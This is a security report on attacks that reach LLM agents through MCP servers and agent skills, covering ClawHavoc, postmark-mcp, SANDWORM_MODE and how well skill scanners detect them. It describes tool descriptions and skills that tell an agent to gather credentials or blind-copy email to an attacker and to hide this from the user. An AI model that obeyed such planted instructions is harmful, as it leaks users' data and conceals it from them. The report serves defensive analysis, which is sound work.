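# Supply-chain and side-channel risks in the tools of LLM agents: MCP dependencies, data exfiltration and indirect prompt injection

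## How agents reach tools, and what a pattern-based check reads

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop to read content, call software tools and act on what they return. Much of what an agent can do comes from add-ons written by other people. Some of these are servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to let AI applications find and call outside tools. Others are skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes scripts. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted the format.

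Add-ons expose users to attacks by strangers. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software the victim chose to trust, such as a server whose author turns hostile. In indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Either attack can end in exfiltration, the movement of data to someone who should not have it. The usual first defence is a scanner that searches an add-on's files for known bad patterns. How much it can catch depends on where in the agent's work the harm occurs, so it helps to follow an ordinary session first.

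### One harmless session

Maria asks the assistant on her laptop to find Tom's email about lunch and put the date in her calendar. She has connected the assistant to two MCP servers, one for her mail and one for her calendar.

The protocol's documentation, Model Context Protocol (2026), calls the assistant a host. The host runs two clients, each of which holds the connection to one server. Each client requests a list of tools from its server, and each entry in the list has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that fixes the inputs the tool accepts. The host merges the lists and passes them to the model. So before the model reads Maria's request, it already has text from the maker of the assistant and the developers of both servers.

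*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way. The software builds a prompt, which is a list of items ending with the user's message. It converts the list into tokens, which are numbers that stand for fragments of text. The model then produces more tokens, which form either an answer or a request for a tool call.

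The model requests a search of Maria's mail but cannot send the request itself. The host intercepts the request and can check it or ask Maria before the client for the mail server passes it on. The Model Context Protocol specification for tools recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, but developers may leave this step out. Once it receives the request, the mail server searches the mailbox with the access Maria granted when she connected the server.

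When Tom's email comes back, the host appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. Tom has no rights over Maria's laptop or calendar, but the model requests a new calendar entry for Friday at noon based on his email. The calendar server creates the entry, again with Maria's permissions, and returns a confirmation, which the host also adds to the prompt. The model then writes a closing message and the loop stops.

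By this point, four parties besides Maria have put text in front of the model: the maker of the assistant, the developers of the two servers, and Tom. Every action ran on Maria's authority. She could have inspected both calls, but real tasks are longer, and Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, includes consent fatigue. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) nonetheless consider human approval the main defence against a harmful call, and often the only one, in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security.

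### Servers and their permissions

A local Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program on the user's machine, and it often runs with all the rights of the user's account. A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the client reaches it over the web. Under the MCP architecture, the host keeps the full conversation, and neither kind of server should be able to read it or see into other servers. However, a server receives whatever the model writes into a tool call, and the model may draw on anything in its prompt when writing that call.

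Sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what running code can reach, do not necessarily cover these servers. The one Bolin describes applies only to the command-line tool that comes with Codex. Tools from MCP servers run outside it and must supply their own safeguards. Users can also grant far wider permissions than the job requires. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) gives the example of the server for GitHub, the code-hosting site. Users granted it blanket access, which let its tools read private repositories and write what they found into public ones.

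The model chooses tools based on their descriptions. Shen and colleagues point out that a tool description is free text that the protocol does not validate and most monitoring systems do not show. A tool's author can therefore hide instructions to the model in the description, an attack that researchers call tool poisoning. The list of tools may also change after the user has approved a server, and the NSA warns that this often happens without a new request for consent.

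### Skills, registries and package runners

A skill is simpler to make than a server because its author does not have to write code. The Agent Skills *Specification* defines a skill as a folder with at least one file, SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. According to Anthropic, the agent starts by loading the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede any conversation. It reads the rest of SKILL.md only when a task seems to need that skill, and opens the other files as it needs them.

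The product determines what a skill's scripts can access. Li and colleagues observe that the same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code now offers isolation modes too. They see a deeper problem in the fact that skill authors don't have to declare what their skills need. The specification has an optional field for pre-approved tools, but it is still experimental and comes with no enforcement. Without a binding declaration, neither a user nor an auditing program can judge whether a given sandbox is restrictive enough.

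People find servers and skills through registries, public catalogues from which they install software by name. The plugins that OpenAI offered for ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 had to pass a review before publication. MCP has no such requirement, and Li and colleagues found none at the major skill marketplaces. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the official catalogue of servers stores only entries that point to packages elsewhere, for instance on npm and PyPI, the main catalogues for JavaScript and Python. It verifies that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, and its maintainers can take down malicious entries. They leave code scanning to the package catalogues and to marketplaces that reuse the list, so users can't learn from an entry how a server behaves.

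Many users never install a local server separately. Instead, they use a package runner, which downloads a package and its third-party dependencies and starts it in one step. RapidDev's tutorial *MCP architecture explained* shows a typical configuration in which the host starts a file server through npx, the package runner for npm. This is convenient, but it leaves no pause between download and execution for anyone to inspect the files.

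### Why a model can take data for instructions

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until early 2023, researchers had mostly assumed that anyone trying to manipulate a language model would be the person typing into it. The paper argued that an attacker could remotely steer another person's session by placing instructions in material an application was likely to retrieve. It compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's code. The researchers demonstrated the attack against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4. When Bing Chat's browser sidebar was open, text on a web page could influence the model even if the visitor could not see that text. Their taxonomy of consequences included data theft, fraud and injected text that spreads from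 one user's assistant to another's.

Older systems had a similar weakness. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that this ended in the 1980s, when a new signalling system moved the control signals to a separate channel. Database software had a similar flaw, SQL injection, which let text typed into a form run as a database command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's entry to the database separately.

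David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may have no equivalent fix. A database engine treats commands and stored values differently, but a model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, which include both Maria's request and Tom's email. Codex does give the messages in its prompt roles in a fixed order of priority, and developers train models to respect such an order. David C sees these measures as adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. They can make an attack less likely to succeed, but he expects some risk to remain, and designers have to plan for it.

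David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges induces to act on their behalf. Maria's assistant fits the description, since Tom's words could prompt an action that Tom had no right to take. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule would stop a malicious email from affecting Maria's calendar, but it would also block the lunch appointment, which makes it hard to apply to agents that are useful only because they act on other people's messages.

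### What a pattern-based rule reads, and when

A pattern-based rule flags any text or code that matches a fixed description, usually written as a regular expression, a compact notation for a family of character strings. For example, a rule against unencrypted web links might use the expression `http://\S+`, which matches "http://" followed by any run of characters without a space. This rule would flag a script that sends files over an unencrypted connection, but also a harmless instruction page that mentions an old link. It would miss a script that sends the same files to a stranger over an encrypted connection.

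Such rules are fast, need little compute, and produce the same result every time. Scanner makers rarely rely on them alone. Cisco's *Your Agent Trusts Things You Never Approved* describes a scanner that reads SKILL.md and every bundled script and resource before anyone trusts the skill. It combines pattern matching with an analysis of how data would flow through the code and a review of what the text means. PyPI's *Security scanner for Agent Skills packages* describes a similar combination and warns that a scan without findings does not guarantee safety.

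Precision and recall describe how well a detector works. Suppose a marketplace holds 100 skills, 10 of them malicious, and a scanner flags 12, of which 6 are malicious. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 6 of 12, or 50%. Recall is the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags, 6 of 10, or 60%. The share of all skills judged correctly is a poor measure here, because the scanner is right about 90 of the 100 and a scanner that flagged nothing would be too. Precision depends heavily on how rare malicious skills are. If the marketplace held 1,000 skills, still with only 10 malicious, and the same scanner wrongly flagged harmless skills at the same rate, it would raise 66 false alarms alongside its 6 correct flags, and its precision would fall to about 8%.

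Most scans check the author's published files before installation. Some marketplaces repeat these scans. OpenClaw, an agent project, re-scans every active skill on its marketplace, ClawHub, each day, which can expose a skill whose published files have become malicious. Even a better or more frequent scan of those files leaves out three things.

The first is code that arrives after the scan. Li and colleagues note that a SKILL.md file may direct the agent to run a script that downloads and executes a program from the internet. A rule can flag the download, but the program is not among the scanned files and may change later. A package runner that fetches dependencies at launch creates the same gap. With a remote server, the user's scanner never has the code.

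The scanner also misses content that the agent reads later, such as Tom's email, which he had not written when it ran. A filter could search each incoming message for known bad phrases, but David C is wary of this approach because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. OpenClaw likewise concedes that harmful instructions written in plain language in a skill match no virus signature.

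The files also cannot show which data will leave at run time. A mail skill has to be able to send mail, but whether a particular message contains a password depends on what the agent has read and what it writes. The MCP tools specification therefore recommends that the client show the user the inputs of a call before sending it.

### Three names for data that leaves

Ordinary exfiltration uses a route built to carry data, such as an email or an upload. A side channel leaks information through something that nobody built, or monitors, as a route for data. For example, a passer-by can see from a lit office window that someone is working late. If the person inside switches the lamp on and off to send a message, the window becomes a covert channel, which is a side channel used deliberately to send data. A defender can look for and remove the code or agent sending data through a covert channel,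 but a side channel can leak information even when every program behaves as its author intended. Press reports often use "side channel" for any overlooked way out, including a plain web request that nobody thought to block.

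## Skill scanners on the ClawHub marketplace

ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace, began scanning its whole catalogue only after attackers had uploaded many malicious skills. It now runs three scanners on every skill, and OpenClaw has published the results for tens of thousands of skills. These results show how much the scanners disagree. Measuring how many malicious skills a scanner misses, and how many of its alarms are false, also requires tests on skills already known to be malicious or harmless.

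### The ClawHavoc campaign

Antiy's *ClawHavoc* reports that on 1 February 2026 the security company Koi discovered a coordinated attack on ClawHub. Koi (2026) had audited all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace. An OpenClaw agent took part in the audit, and a researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding. The audit found 341 malicious skills, about 12% of the total. Koi attributed 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

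The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, trading bots, video summarisers and similar tools. Their professional-looking documentation said the user had to install another program for the skill to work, and that program was malware. On Macs it stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers kept the malware on other sites, so the skill itself needed to contain little more than the misleading instruction. The six skills outside the main campaign worked differently. One posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, which held credentials, to an outside address.

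By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count had risen to 824. The new finds included fake security scanners.

The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported that ClawHub responded that month by starting to check every published skill with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub computes a hash of the skill's files, a short fingerprint that changes if the files change, and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has no analysis on record, ClawHub uploads the files, and a language model summarises what the code does. ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign verdict, leaves suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocks downloads of malicious ones.

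Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. Two installed data-stealing software on Macs, with a lure almost identical to ClawHavoc's. The author of a third had built it to get past the scanners. The remaining two contained no malware in the usual sense. One offered financial advice and recommended products through links that earned its publisher a commission. It fetched the list of products from a website at each use, so the publisher could change the recommendations after installation. The other instructed agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet as part of a scheme to inflate the price of a token. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

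### Three scanners and a verdict

OpenClaw came to regard malware scanning as mostly solved, but not the risks specific to agents. For example, a skill described as a summariser for a user's logs might include a script that sends them elsewhere. A legitimate skill might direct an agent to a tool that wipes a live system if the agent sets one option wrongly. Antivirus software was not designed to catch either problem. On 1 June 2026, ClawHub therefore announced a partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose scanner SkillSpector combines fixed checks with a language model that analyses the skill.

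*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) explains how SkillSpector differs from the other two scanners and reports how often each one flagged a skill. Its data cover the latest public versions of 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026.

| Scanner | What it inspects | What it tends to miss | Skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, using about 70 antivirus engines and services that rate web addresses | Instructions that give an agent too much authority or hide what a skill does | 5,225 (7.7%) |
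| Static analysis | Text and code, using patterns for dangerous commands, exposed passwords and untrusted download sources | The purpose of the code and whether the skill discloses it | 4,434 (6.6%) |
| SkillSpector | Instructions, declared capabilities and metadata, compared with the skill's stated purpose | Known malware, bundled code it has not read and behaviour at run time | 32,856 (48.7%) |

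In a step OpenClaw calls ClawScan, an agent built on OpenAI's Codex then reads all three results, along with the skill's origin and moderation history, and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. A SkillSpector finding is advisory and never blocks a skill by itself.

The three scanners mostly flagged different skills, although OpenClaw had expected them to agree on most. Slightly more than half of the skills in the set (35,600) were flagged by at least one scanner, but 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. All three scanners flagged the same 468 skills, or 0.69% of the set.

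Much of this disagreement arises because SkillSpector flagged more than six times as many skills as either of the other scanners. Most of its flags therefore could not have had a match, and it accounts for 91% of the flags raised by only one scanner. VirusTotal and static analysis make a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills. Together they flagged 9,073 skills, but only 586 of these, about 6%, were flagged by both. If each had flagged the same number of skills at random, they would have had about 340 in common. A flag from one is therefore only weak evidence that the other will flag the same skill, even though both examine the bundled files.

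ClawScan classified 25,504 skills as suspicious. SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% of these, compared with 12.7% for VirusTotal. ClawScan classified only 206 skills as malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8% (14 skills). Koc and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that malware sits in bundled code, which antivirus engines scan, while excessive or undisclosed powers show up in the instructions.

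That explanation is plausible for VirusTotal but incomplete for SkillSpector, which flagged 32.7% of the skills that ClawScan called clean. If SkillSpector simply could not detect malware, it should still have flagged malicious skills for other reasons, about as often as it flagged clean ones. It may have returned no result for many of the malicious skills, which the study counts as no flag.

The language model GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of these labels, and the released data include none from humans. The model had read the scanners' results before it decided, so it may have called a skill malicious because VirusTotal had. VirusTotal's 72.8% is therefore not a measure of recall. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which make two of the tools. They acknowledge the circularity and present the study as a measure of agreement between detectors, not of correctness.

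Individual cases show why a scanner's flag is hard to interpret. One skill copies a user's meeting notes to local files through the user's existing login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawScan rated it clean because the skill openly describes what it does. A Roku TV remote-control skill, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, was rated suspicious because it also accepted commands through channels that its documentation barely mentioned. Even data exfiltration warnings do little to distinguish clean skills from suspicious ones. SkillSpector raised them for 2.9% of clean skills and 3.9% of suspicious ones, since many useful skills exist to send data somewhere.

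### A test with known answers

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, a study from August 2026, avoided automated verdicts by making the malicious skills themselves. They built 266, mostly by inserting attacks into real skills, and added 2,000 real skills that they treated as benign. The scanner they tested never runs a skill. It analyses the text and code in five stages:

1. It counts dangerous keywords and constructions with more than 50 weighted regular expressions and adjusts the count for the length of the text.
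2. It compares statistical properties of the files, such as how random the characters look, with those of ordinary skills. Encrypted or encoded material stands out.
3. It traces the flow of data through the code. A script that reads a password, encodes it and sends it over the web forms a complete chain and gets the highest score for this stage.
4. It looks for unusual combinations of imported software libraries.
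5. It compares the abilities that SKILL.md declares with what the code does.

The scanner combines the five results into a score from 0 to 100. The data-flow stage has the greatest weight because complete chains are rare in harmless code. A skill gets extra points if several stages find something suspicious. The scanner flags any skill that scores 25 or more.

The scanner flagged 26 of 28 skills that exfiltrated data (93%), but only 5 of 12 that contained prompt injection (42%). Those five included code blocks that the pattern rules recognised. The rules could not detect malicious instructions written in plain prose. The scanner flagged only 8 of 29 skills that fetched and ran a script from elsewhere, which is the general approach used in ClawHavoc.

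The scanner missed all 11 skills that destroyed the user's files. They used the same standard functions as an ordinary clean-up script and sent nothing over the network, so no stage of the scanner flagged them. Flagging every deletion command would also catch many legitimate skills. Whether a deletion is malicious depends on which files the user wanted to keep, which the code does not show.

These samples are small. Five detections out of 12 are compatible with a true rate of about 15% to 72%, and none out of 11 with a rate as high as 28%. The 100% detection rate for supply-chain attacks is based on only two skills. The explanation for the missed deletions is therefore stronger evidence than the 0% detection rate itself. Chen and colleagues also warn that a determined attacker would disguise an attack better than they did.

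Across all classes, precision was 63.4% and recall 62.4%. Cross-validation, which repeats the test on five divisions of the data, gave almost the same recall but a precision of 89.4%. Neither precision figure applies to a marketplace where malicious skills are much rarer than the nearly 12% in this test.

### How common malicious skills are

Published estimates differ greatly, largely because they count different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 42,447 skills from two other marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025. It analysed the 31,132 that remained after removing duplicates, near-empty files and other unsuitable entries. The study's headline figure of 26.1% is the share of these analysed skills that had at least one vulnerability (8,126).

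"Vulnerability" here covers deliberate malware, careless code and risky habits that may never harm anyone. In a sample the researchers sorted by type, the most common pattern was a dependency (other people's code that the skill installs) listed without a fixed version. They classed 5.2% of skills as having a high-severity pattern that strongly suggested malicious intent, but did not run the skills to confirm it.

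*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 skills collected from the same two marketplaces in January 2026. Pattern rules and a language model flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and monitored its files and network connections. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers independently reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original sample. The marketplaces later removed all 157.

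A single publisher produced 85 of the malicious skills from one template, each impersonating a different brand. Many of the skills stole credentials or ran code from elsewhere, while a smaller group manipulated the agent. One email skill told the agent to send the attacker a hidden copy of every message and not to tell the user. Of the individual problems, 84.2% were in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in executable code, which limits what a scanner built for program code can find.

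The figure of 157 is a lower bound. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, so malware that waits for a certain date or a particular kind of machine could have stayed inactive. The researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed and found such triggers in 93.2% of the 413. In an appendix, they call these skills dormant malware, but a condition in a script does not prove bad intent, and nobody saw these skills do harm.

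Counts of malicious skills on ClawHub also vary. In *Technical Report*, a study by the security company Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) examined 3,984 skills in the same week that Koi published its first count. They confirmed 76 as malicious, while Koi reported 341 in a smaller catalogue, but they said they had not had time to review every skill their detectors flagged.

### What happens when malicious skills are rare

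In the SkillsMetric results, the scanner's recall of 62.4% means it caught 166 of the 266 malicious skills. Of all its flags, 63.4% were correct, so it must also have raised about 96 false alarms. Across the 2,000 benign skills, that is a false-alarm rate of about 4.8%.

Now suppose a marketplace holds 100,000 skills and has the confirmed malicious rate of 157 in 98,380. About 160 of its skills are malicious, and the scanner catches 100 of them. It also wrongly flags 4.8% of the 99,840 harmless skills, or roughly 4,800. Only about 2% of the roughly 4,900 flags are correct. The scanner's detection and false-alarm rates are the same as in the test, but harmless skills now outnumber malicious ones by more than 600 to 1 instead of fewer than 8 to 1.

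The same calculation gives very different results for other estimates of how common malicious skills are.

| Share of skills that are malicious | Source of the estimate | Catches per 100,000 skills | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | Liu, Chen and colleagues, two marketplaces, January 2026 | 100 | 4,800 | 2% |
| 0.31% | ClawScan verdicts, ClawHub, May 2026 | 190 | 4,800 | 4% |
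| 11.9% | Koi, ClawHub, February 2026 | 7,450 | 4,200 | 64% |

The scanner's flags on ClawHub might therefore have been right about as often during ClawHavoc as in the test. If all the dormant triggers that Liu, Chen and colleagues describe belonged to malware, the malware rate on their two marketplaces would be about 4%, and roughly a third of the flags would be right. So when a marketplace removes the malware it finds, the precision of its scanner falls.

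The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. It drops to about 1% if calculated from the cross-validated precision of 89.4%. At the confirmed rate of 0.16%, the scanner would then raise nearly 1,000 false alarms for its 100 catches, so about 9% of its flags would be correct.

Chen and colleagues ran their scanner on 138,133 real skills and flagged 2,414, or 1.75%. At that rate, it would flag 1,750 of 100,000 skills. If 100 of those were malicious, just under 6% of the flags would be correct. Even if the scanner found all 160 malicious skills among the 100,000, only 9% would be correct. The actual share was probably lower, because the scan read only the SKILL.md files, not the scripts. When the researchers inspected the highest-scoring skills, they found mostly legitimate security tools, such as programs for testing a network's defences, which need dangerous-looking code to work.

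Measured precision can be just as low. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared their results with those of Cisco's scanner, which they describe as regex-based, and calculated that the scanner's precision was at most 1.1%. That figure assumes the 157 confirmed skills were the only malicious ones. The scanner had flagged example commands in documentation, fake passwords in test files and routine clean-up instructions.

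Alfred and Bob (2026) describe a similar experience at the small firm Workloft in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*. They ran SkillSpector without its language model on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files, and it produced 276 findings rated high or critical. They had to read every one, and found nothing malicious. Some of the false alarms came from skills that quoted a typical injected instruction in order to warn the agent against it. The false alarms did not make the scanner useless, since it blocked 9 of 10 malicious skills that they had planted.

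### Cheap scans as a first filter

Developers of these scanners defend static scanning as triage, a fast first pass that selects skills for slower review. SkillsMetric processed 142 skills a second, so it could scan 100,000 in about 12 minutes. Chen and colleagues estimate that a language model reviews about one skill a second, so it would need 28 hours to review the same number, but only half an hour to review the 1,750 flagged skills.

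Some evidence suggests that the second step helps. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested their detection system on 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, 63 of which had a vulnerability. Pattern rules alone had a precision of 71.4% and a recall of 91.2%. Having a language model review the flagged skills raised precision to 86.7%, cutting false alarms from about 23 to 8, but lowered recall to 82.5%. Liu, Wang and colleagues had deliberately made the rules broad because a later step can dismiss a false alarm but cannot recover a vulnerable skill that the rules missed.

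Chen and colleagues propose a system that would block skills scoring 45 points or more, send those with middling scores to a language model, and rely on a sandbox to contain whatever remained. One weakness is that a skill that deletes the user's files may score close to zero, so the language model would never review it. At the threshold they tested, 38% of the malicious skills would have skipped the review. Automatic blocking would also risk stopping legitimate security tools, which received most of the highest scores among real skills.

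ClawHub avoids the first problem by having a language model review every new version of a skill, whatever the scanners found. This uses far more computing power, and OpenClaw reports thousands of reviews a day. Snyk's researchers suggest instead that a marketplace hold back any skill with a critical finding until a person has checked it. Their critical detectors, which combine fixed rules with language models, flagged 90% to 100% of confirmed malicious skills and none of the 100 most popular skills on another marketplace, skills.sh. But the researchers had found those malicious skills by reviewing what the detectors flagged, which partly explains the high detection rate. Zero false alarms in 100 skills is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as about 3%. On a marketplace where only 0.16% of skills are malicious, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber correct detections.

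Semantic review can also miss malicious skills. In June 2026, Trail of Bits got malicious test skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh (*The sorry state of skill distribution*, 2026). Malicious skills also kept arriving. In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) described new examples after an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills.

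The model that runs a skill may provide some protection. Chen and colleagues gave malicious skills to two models in a sandbox with fake credentials. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked the credentials in 1 of 150 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12 of 236. This is weak evidence about which model is safer, because they received different sets of skills and both companies have since released newer models. Claude and the static scanner tended to miss different attacks. Claude recognised the threat in 84% of the skills that ran a harmful binary program, while the scanner flagged 42%. When malicious data was hidden inside other content, Claude recognised 56% and the scanner flagged 93%.

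Koc and colleagues consider a trial run in a sandbox the most accurate test for skills that pass all these checks, because it records which tools a skill calls and where data goes. They add that this is expensive for a whole marketplace. A short trial can also miss dormant malware, as the 60-second runs showed. A trial also cannot establish what a benign skill will do when it later reads a web page with planted instructions, and Snyk's researchers found that 17.7% of ClawHub's skills handle third-party content. Users therefore need protection while a skill is in use. Chen and colleagues recommend running skills in a sandbox with reduced privileges. Unit 42 advises organisations to monitor outgoing connections and investigate any that the skill's documentation does not mention.

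## The postmark-mcp package and other malicious or flawed MCP servers

In September 2025, Koi described the email tool postmark-mcp as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. It stole messages by having a legitimate email service send an extra copy of each, so watching for unexpected connections, as Unit 42 advises, would not have exposed it. Three later cases caused damage in other ways, and in one of them the server's developer was honest.

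### One added line

Companies use Postmark to send email from their own software. Postmark had published the code of an MCP server on GitHub that let AI assistants send mail through a customer's Postmark account. On 15 September 2025, an npm user with 31 other packages uploaded a copy of that code under the name postmark-mcp. The name was available because Postmark, as it later stated, had never published its server on npm.

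The copy worked as advertised up to version 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that blind-copied outgoing emails to an outside address. Koi linked the address's domain to the developer.

Both Koi and Postmark say the developer built trust over 15 harmless versions. However, Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates every version between 15 and 17 September, which left two days for trust to grow. People probably trusted the package more for Postmark's name and the working code than for its version history. The files also listed the author as Jabal Torres, whom Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* identifies as the Postmark employee who created the real project.

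Users had little reason to notice the change, because their emails still arrived. The code Snyk published shows that the server's reply to the model included the intended recipient, the subject and a message number, but not the extra address. A user who checked a call before approving it would also have seen nothing odd, because the tool's inputs had no blind-copy field and the server added the address after receiving the call.

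The theft also looked like ordinary email activity. Many companies blind-copy their outgoing mail to an archive or a sales database, so a rule that flagged every blind copy would raise constant false alarms. A check for tool poisoning would have missed the theft because the tool descriptions contained no hidden instructions.

A person reading the files of version 1.0.16 could still have found the line, which was not disguised and contained the full address. Comparing the file with the previous version would have made the line obvious, since Snyk found no other notable difference between 1.0.15 and 1.0.18. But anyone who had reviewed the harmless version 1.0.15 and then accepted updates automatically would have run the malicious code without reviewing it.

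Koi's monitoring software flagged the new version because its behaviour had changed. Koi contacted the developer, who did not reply and deleted the package from npm, but the installed copies kept running. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software threats, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version.

### How much mail the developer received

Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the developer. It assumed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that each of these 300 downloads represented one organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day.

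Only the number of downloads was measured. The Hacker News reports a total of 1,643 before the package disappeared, so Koi's weekly figure covers nearly all of the roughly ten days it was available. Downloads are also a poor guide to the number of users, because npm's counter includes repeat installations and automated copying by mirrors and security scanners, which would have fetched each new version. If 2% of the downloads were in use instead of 20%, the same calculation would give 300 to 1,500 emails a day.

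Koi's statement that the server copied every email is also slightly too broad. In the code Snyk published, the added line affects the ordinary sending tool but not a second tool that sends mail from templates.

Postmark's systems delivered the copies, so its records could probably settle the question, but its statement gives no count. The company says that it had no involvement with the package and that its service remained secure. It advises users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

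### SANDWORM_MODE and the server nobody installed

Users of postmark-mcp chose to install an MCP server, whereas victims of the SANDWORM_MODE campaign thought they were installing ordinary npm packages. The attackers gave their packages names that were slight misspellings of popular ones, including the name of the Claude Code package. The security company Socket first described the campaign in February 2026.

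Raj (2026) reports in *SANDWORM_MODE*, an analysis for the security company Endor Labs, that the packages collected passwords and access tokens from the developer's machine and sent them to the attackers. They used stolen npm and GitHub tokens to spread into the victim's projects. They also wrote a small MCP server to disk and registered it in the settings of coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor.

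This rogue server used tool poisoning: its tool descriptions told the model to collect keys and passwords from the user's files, include them in its tool calls and not mention this to the user. The server only saved the secrets in a local folder, and Raj found no code that sent them any further, although his introduction describes the result as exfiltration. He suggests that the feature was unfinished or that the attackers planned to collect the files later. The known thefts therefore came from the rest of the malware, which did not need an AI assistant.

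Anyone who opened one of these packages would have had good reason to suspect it. One imitated a small, readable library but contained a few lines of code that loaded a large scrambled file. Endor Labs' scanner flagged the packages within two to five minutes of publication. Scanning worked much better here than it could have for postmark-mcp, where the malicious line looked like a normal setting.

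The scanner caught the packages but not the MCP server, which did not exist until the malware had run. A user who vetted every server before installing it would have missed this one, but could have found it as an unfamiliar entry in the assistant's settings. Snyk recommended its MCP-Scan tool after the postmark-mcp incident, though it conceded that the attack had used a backdoor in code rather than planted instructions. The tool lists the servers on a machine and looks for tool poisoning, so it is better suited to a case like SANDWORM_MODE.

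### Fake exchange tools that acted at launch

In late November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported on malicious servers that attacked as soon as an agent started them. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes two that posed as tools for checking a trader's points and eligibility on Lighter and Aster, cryptocurrency exchanges whose traders earn points towards token giveaways. To use one, a person had to copy it from GitHub and add it to an agent.

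Starting the server also started a hidden task. In Apiiro's test on an isolated Windows machine, the server installed its dependencies and downloaded an encrypted program after about 18 seconds. On a later start, it reached the same point in about 7 seconds. This happened before the agent had called a tool, so there was no tool call for the user to refuse.

The malware included a program that stole data and another that watched the clipboard. When a user copied a cryptocurrency address, the clipboard program replaced it with one of 23 addresses chosen by the attackers. Those addresses had received about $49,900, valued at mid-November prices. An earlier campaign had spread the same malware by other means, so the total may include money that the fake servers didn't steal. Apiiro published no count of victims.

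The attackers put much of their effort into making their projects look popular. Apiiro tried 54 searches that a developer might run on GitHub, and one of the operation's projects came first in 18. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on the projects it measured, 1,222 appeared to have been created in batches. A bot had made all but 104 of the 26,511 recorded code changes, which made the projects look actively maintained.

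A programmer reading the code could have found the startup task, but not the program it downloaded. Scanners that check npm and similar registries had even less evidence, because users copied the server straight from GitHub.

### The breach at Mittwald

Mittwald is a German web-hosting company whose customers include many web agencies. Its MCP server let customers manage their websites, databases and email through an AI assistant. Mittwald ran the server itself, and a flaw in it let an attacker read other customers' session tokens. Nobody had planted malicious code in the server.

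A website issues a session token after a user logs in so that the user does not have to log in again for every action. David (2026) points out in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* that a thief with the token needs neither the password nor the second login step, because the website has already checked both. Each stolen token gave access to every project its owner could reach.

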